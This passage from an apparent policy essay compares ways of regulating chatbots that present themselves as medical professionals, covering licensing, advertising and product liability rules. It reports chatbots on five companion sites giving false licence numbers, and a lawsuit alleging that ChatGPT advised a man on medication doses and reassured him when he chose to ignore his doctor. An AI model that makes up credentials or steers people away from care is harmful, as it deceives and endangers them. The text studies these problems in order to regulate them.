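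A central part of the state's case is that a character gave a false Pennsylvania licence number. Other companies' chatbots have the same problem. *As Pennsylvania cracks down on AI* (White, 2026) describes how a reporter for the news organisation Spotlight PA repeated the state's investigation on ten popular companion and role-playing chatbots. The reporter chose a ready-made doctor character, or wrote a description to create one, then listed some symptoms and asked for a diagnosis. Chatbots on five sites (Talkie, Janitor, Kindroid, Replika and Nomi.AI) gave a false licence number when prompted.

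These results count against any rule that depends on a company's advertising, because the false claim appeared only in conversation. They also don't quite show that anyone was deceived. Someone who writes a doctor character and then asks for its licence number may know that the answer is fiction, while someone who comes across a ready-made psychiatrist character at a difficult time may not. A court could reasonably treat the two cases differently, but a company can fix both by programming its characters never to claim a licence, which is much easier than making their medical advice correct.

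Lawsuits by users are testing whether giving advice is enough to create a duty without any such claim. David Rosenthal, a 39-year-old from Washington, is suing OpenAI under California law, according to CBS News' *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis*. He alleges that ChatGPT helped him choose medications, told him what doses to take and reassured him when he decided to ignore his doctor, and that he ended up in hospital with mental health problems. The Florida man who had a pulmonary embolism, a pastor, has also sued in California. He alleges that ChatGPT often mixed its medical advice with spiritual guidance, according to Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*.

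OpenAI can point to its usage policy, which forbids people to use its products for medical advice or other advice that requires a professional licence, as Law360 reported in an article about an FDA meeting. This is an extreme case of modest labelling, because by OpenAI's own figures hundreds of millions of people use the product this way every week, and the company sells a version called "Health". A court may give the policy some weight, as the judge in Walters did with OpenAI's warnings, but the plaintiffs here acted on the advice, as the passenger in Moffatt did.

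#### Policing advertisements

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, has the best precedent for policing claims about expertise. In 2024 it alleged that DoNotPay, which had advertised its service as "the world's first robot lawyer", had never tested whether the service performed as well as a human lawyer. An order finalized in early 2025 required DoNotPay to pay $193,000 and notify past subscribers, and bars it from claiming without evidence that the service performs like a real lawyer.

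The order requires a company to prove a claim or drop it. To keep calling its chatbot a nurse, a hospital under a similar order would have to show that the chatbot performs like one. It could instead drop the claim and leave the chatbot unchanged. The penalty was also small for a technology company, and it came years after the advertising began.

Britain's advertising industry regulates itself through the Advertising Standards Authority (ASA). The ASA's *Regulating the Illusion of Intelligence in Ads* explains that its code covers advertisements, not the products advertised, so the ASA can't comment on what a chatbot does. It wants advertisers to have evidence for objective claims. It recommends against implying that an AI service can replace a qualified therapist, and strongly discourages claims that such a service is suitable for emergencies. It has already ruled against one AI product's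 advertisement, which made medical claims without authorisation and discouraged essential treatment.

The ASA also allows puffery, meaning exaggeration that nobody takes literally. It once decided that a car insurer's promise to solve people's problems was puffery. A phrase like "trusted, personalized health guidance" would be a harder case, because people choosing a medical service may well take it literally.

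Claims in advertisements are easy to find. The ASA uses AI to help search more than three million online ads a month, according to its *AI as a Marketing Term Report*. No regulator can read private conversations on that scale, and trying to would be alarming. But a regulator could repeat the Spotlight PA reporter's test with a few hundred scripted conversations for each chatbot, and record how often each one claims a licence and how often it misses an emergency.

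### Which model suits a general chatbot

Sorted by what they limit, the rules look like this:

| Rule | Trigger | What it limits | Easiest way round |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK advertising code | Content of an advertisement | Claim | Leave the claim out of the ads |
| FTC's DoNotPay order | Claim without evidence | Claim | Drop the claim |
| California's AB 489 | Terms implying a health licence | Claim | Choose another name |
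| EU Product Liability Directive | Injury from a defect, judged partly by presentation | Output | Argue that advice is not a product |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Intended high-risk use | Output, indirectly, through human oversight | Exclude the use in the terms |
| US device law | Intended medical purpose | Both | Disclaim diagnosis |
| Pennsylvania's medical licensing law | Practising medicine or offering to | Both | Call it role play |
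| Illinois therapy law | Advertising or providing therapy | Both | Sell it as self-help |
| UK Automated Vehicles Act | Reserved or confusing terms | Both | Sell it as driver assistance |

The first three are the easiest to enforce but would do almost nothing about chatbots that aren't marketed as authorities. OpenAI, for example, doesn't advertise ChatGPT as a doctor, so there is no claim to forbid.

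Licensing laws have the opposite fault. If answering a question about symptoms counts as practising medicine, a general chatbot can't lawfully answer one even when its answer is good. Applying the law this way would protect the man from a wrong answer, but it would also deny useful answers to people who can't reach a doctor. These laws work better against chatbots that claim a licence, because stopping that claim deprives people of nothing useful.

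Device law could limit a general chatbot's errors if the FDA decided that foreseeable medical use was enough to make a product a device. The agency would then have to decide how much of the product to review. The two scales in the discussion paper suggest that it could treat advice on symptoms as a separate function and test only that. This would be more workable than reviewing all of ChatGPT because some people ask it about chest pain, which would be unreasonable. Device law already allows the FDA to regulate one function of a product that has several.

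Of the existing rules, the Product Liability Directive suits general chatbots best. It applies to a chatbot that makes no claims if people foreseeably use it for medical advice, even if the chatbot carries a disclaimer. It still lets a court expect more from a product that a hospital presents as a nurse. But it has serious weaknesses. It can be enforced only after someone is hurt and sues, and a court could still decide that a chatbot's answer is information and so not covered. The directive would work best alongside a test of the symptom function before release, which it doesn't provide.

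The Automated Vehicles Act is the better model for the AI nurse because it makes the right to use a word depend on performance. A list of reserved words would still miss confident wording and long explanations. The Act's second offence, for marketing that is likely to confuse, could cover some of these cases if lawmakers extended it to the product's own output.

Lawmakers would also need to know how safe a careful and competent nurse is. Governments have decades of crash statistics for drivers, but few people have measured how often a nurse on a telephone line tells someone having a heart attack to stay at home. The figure of 15 in 1,000 used earlier was invented, and a regulator that wanted to reserve the title would have to replace it with a measured one.
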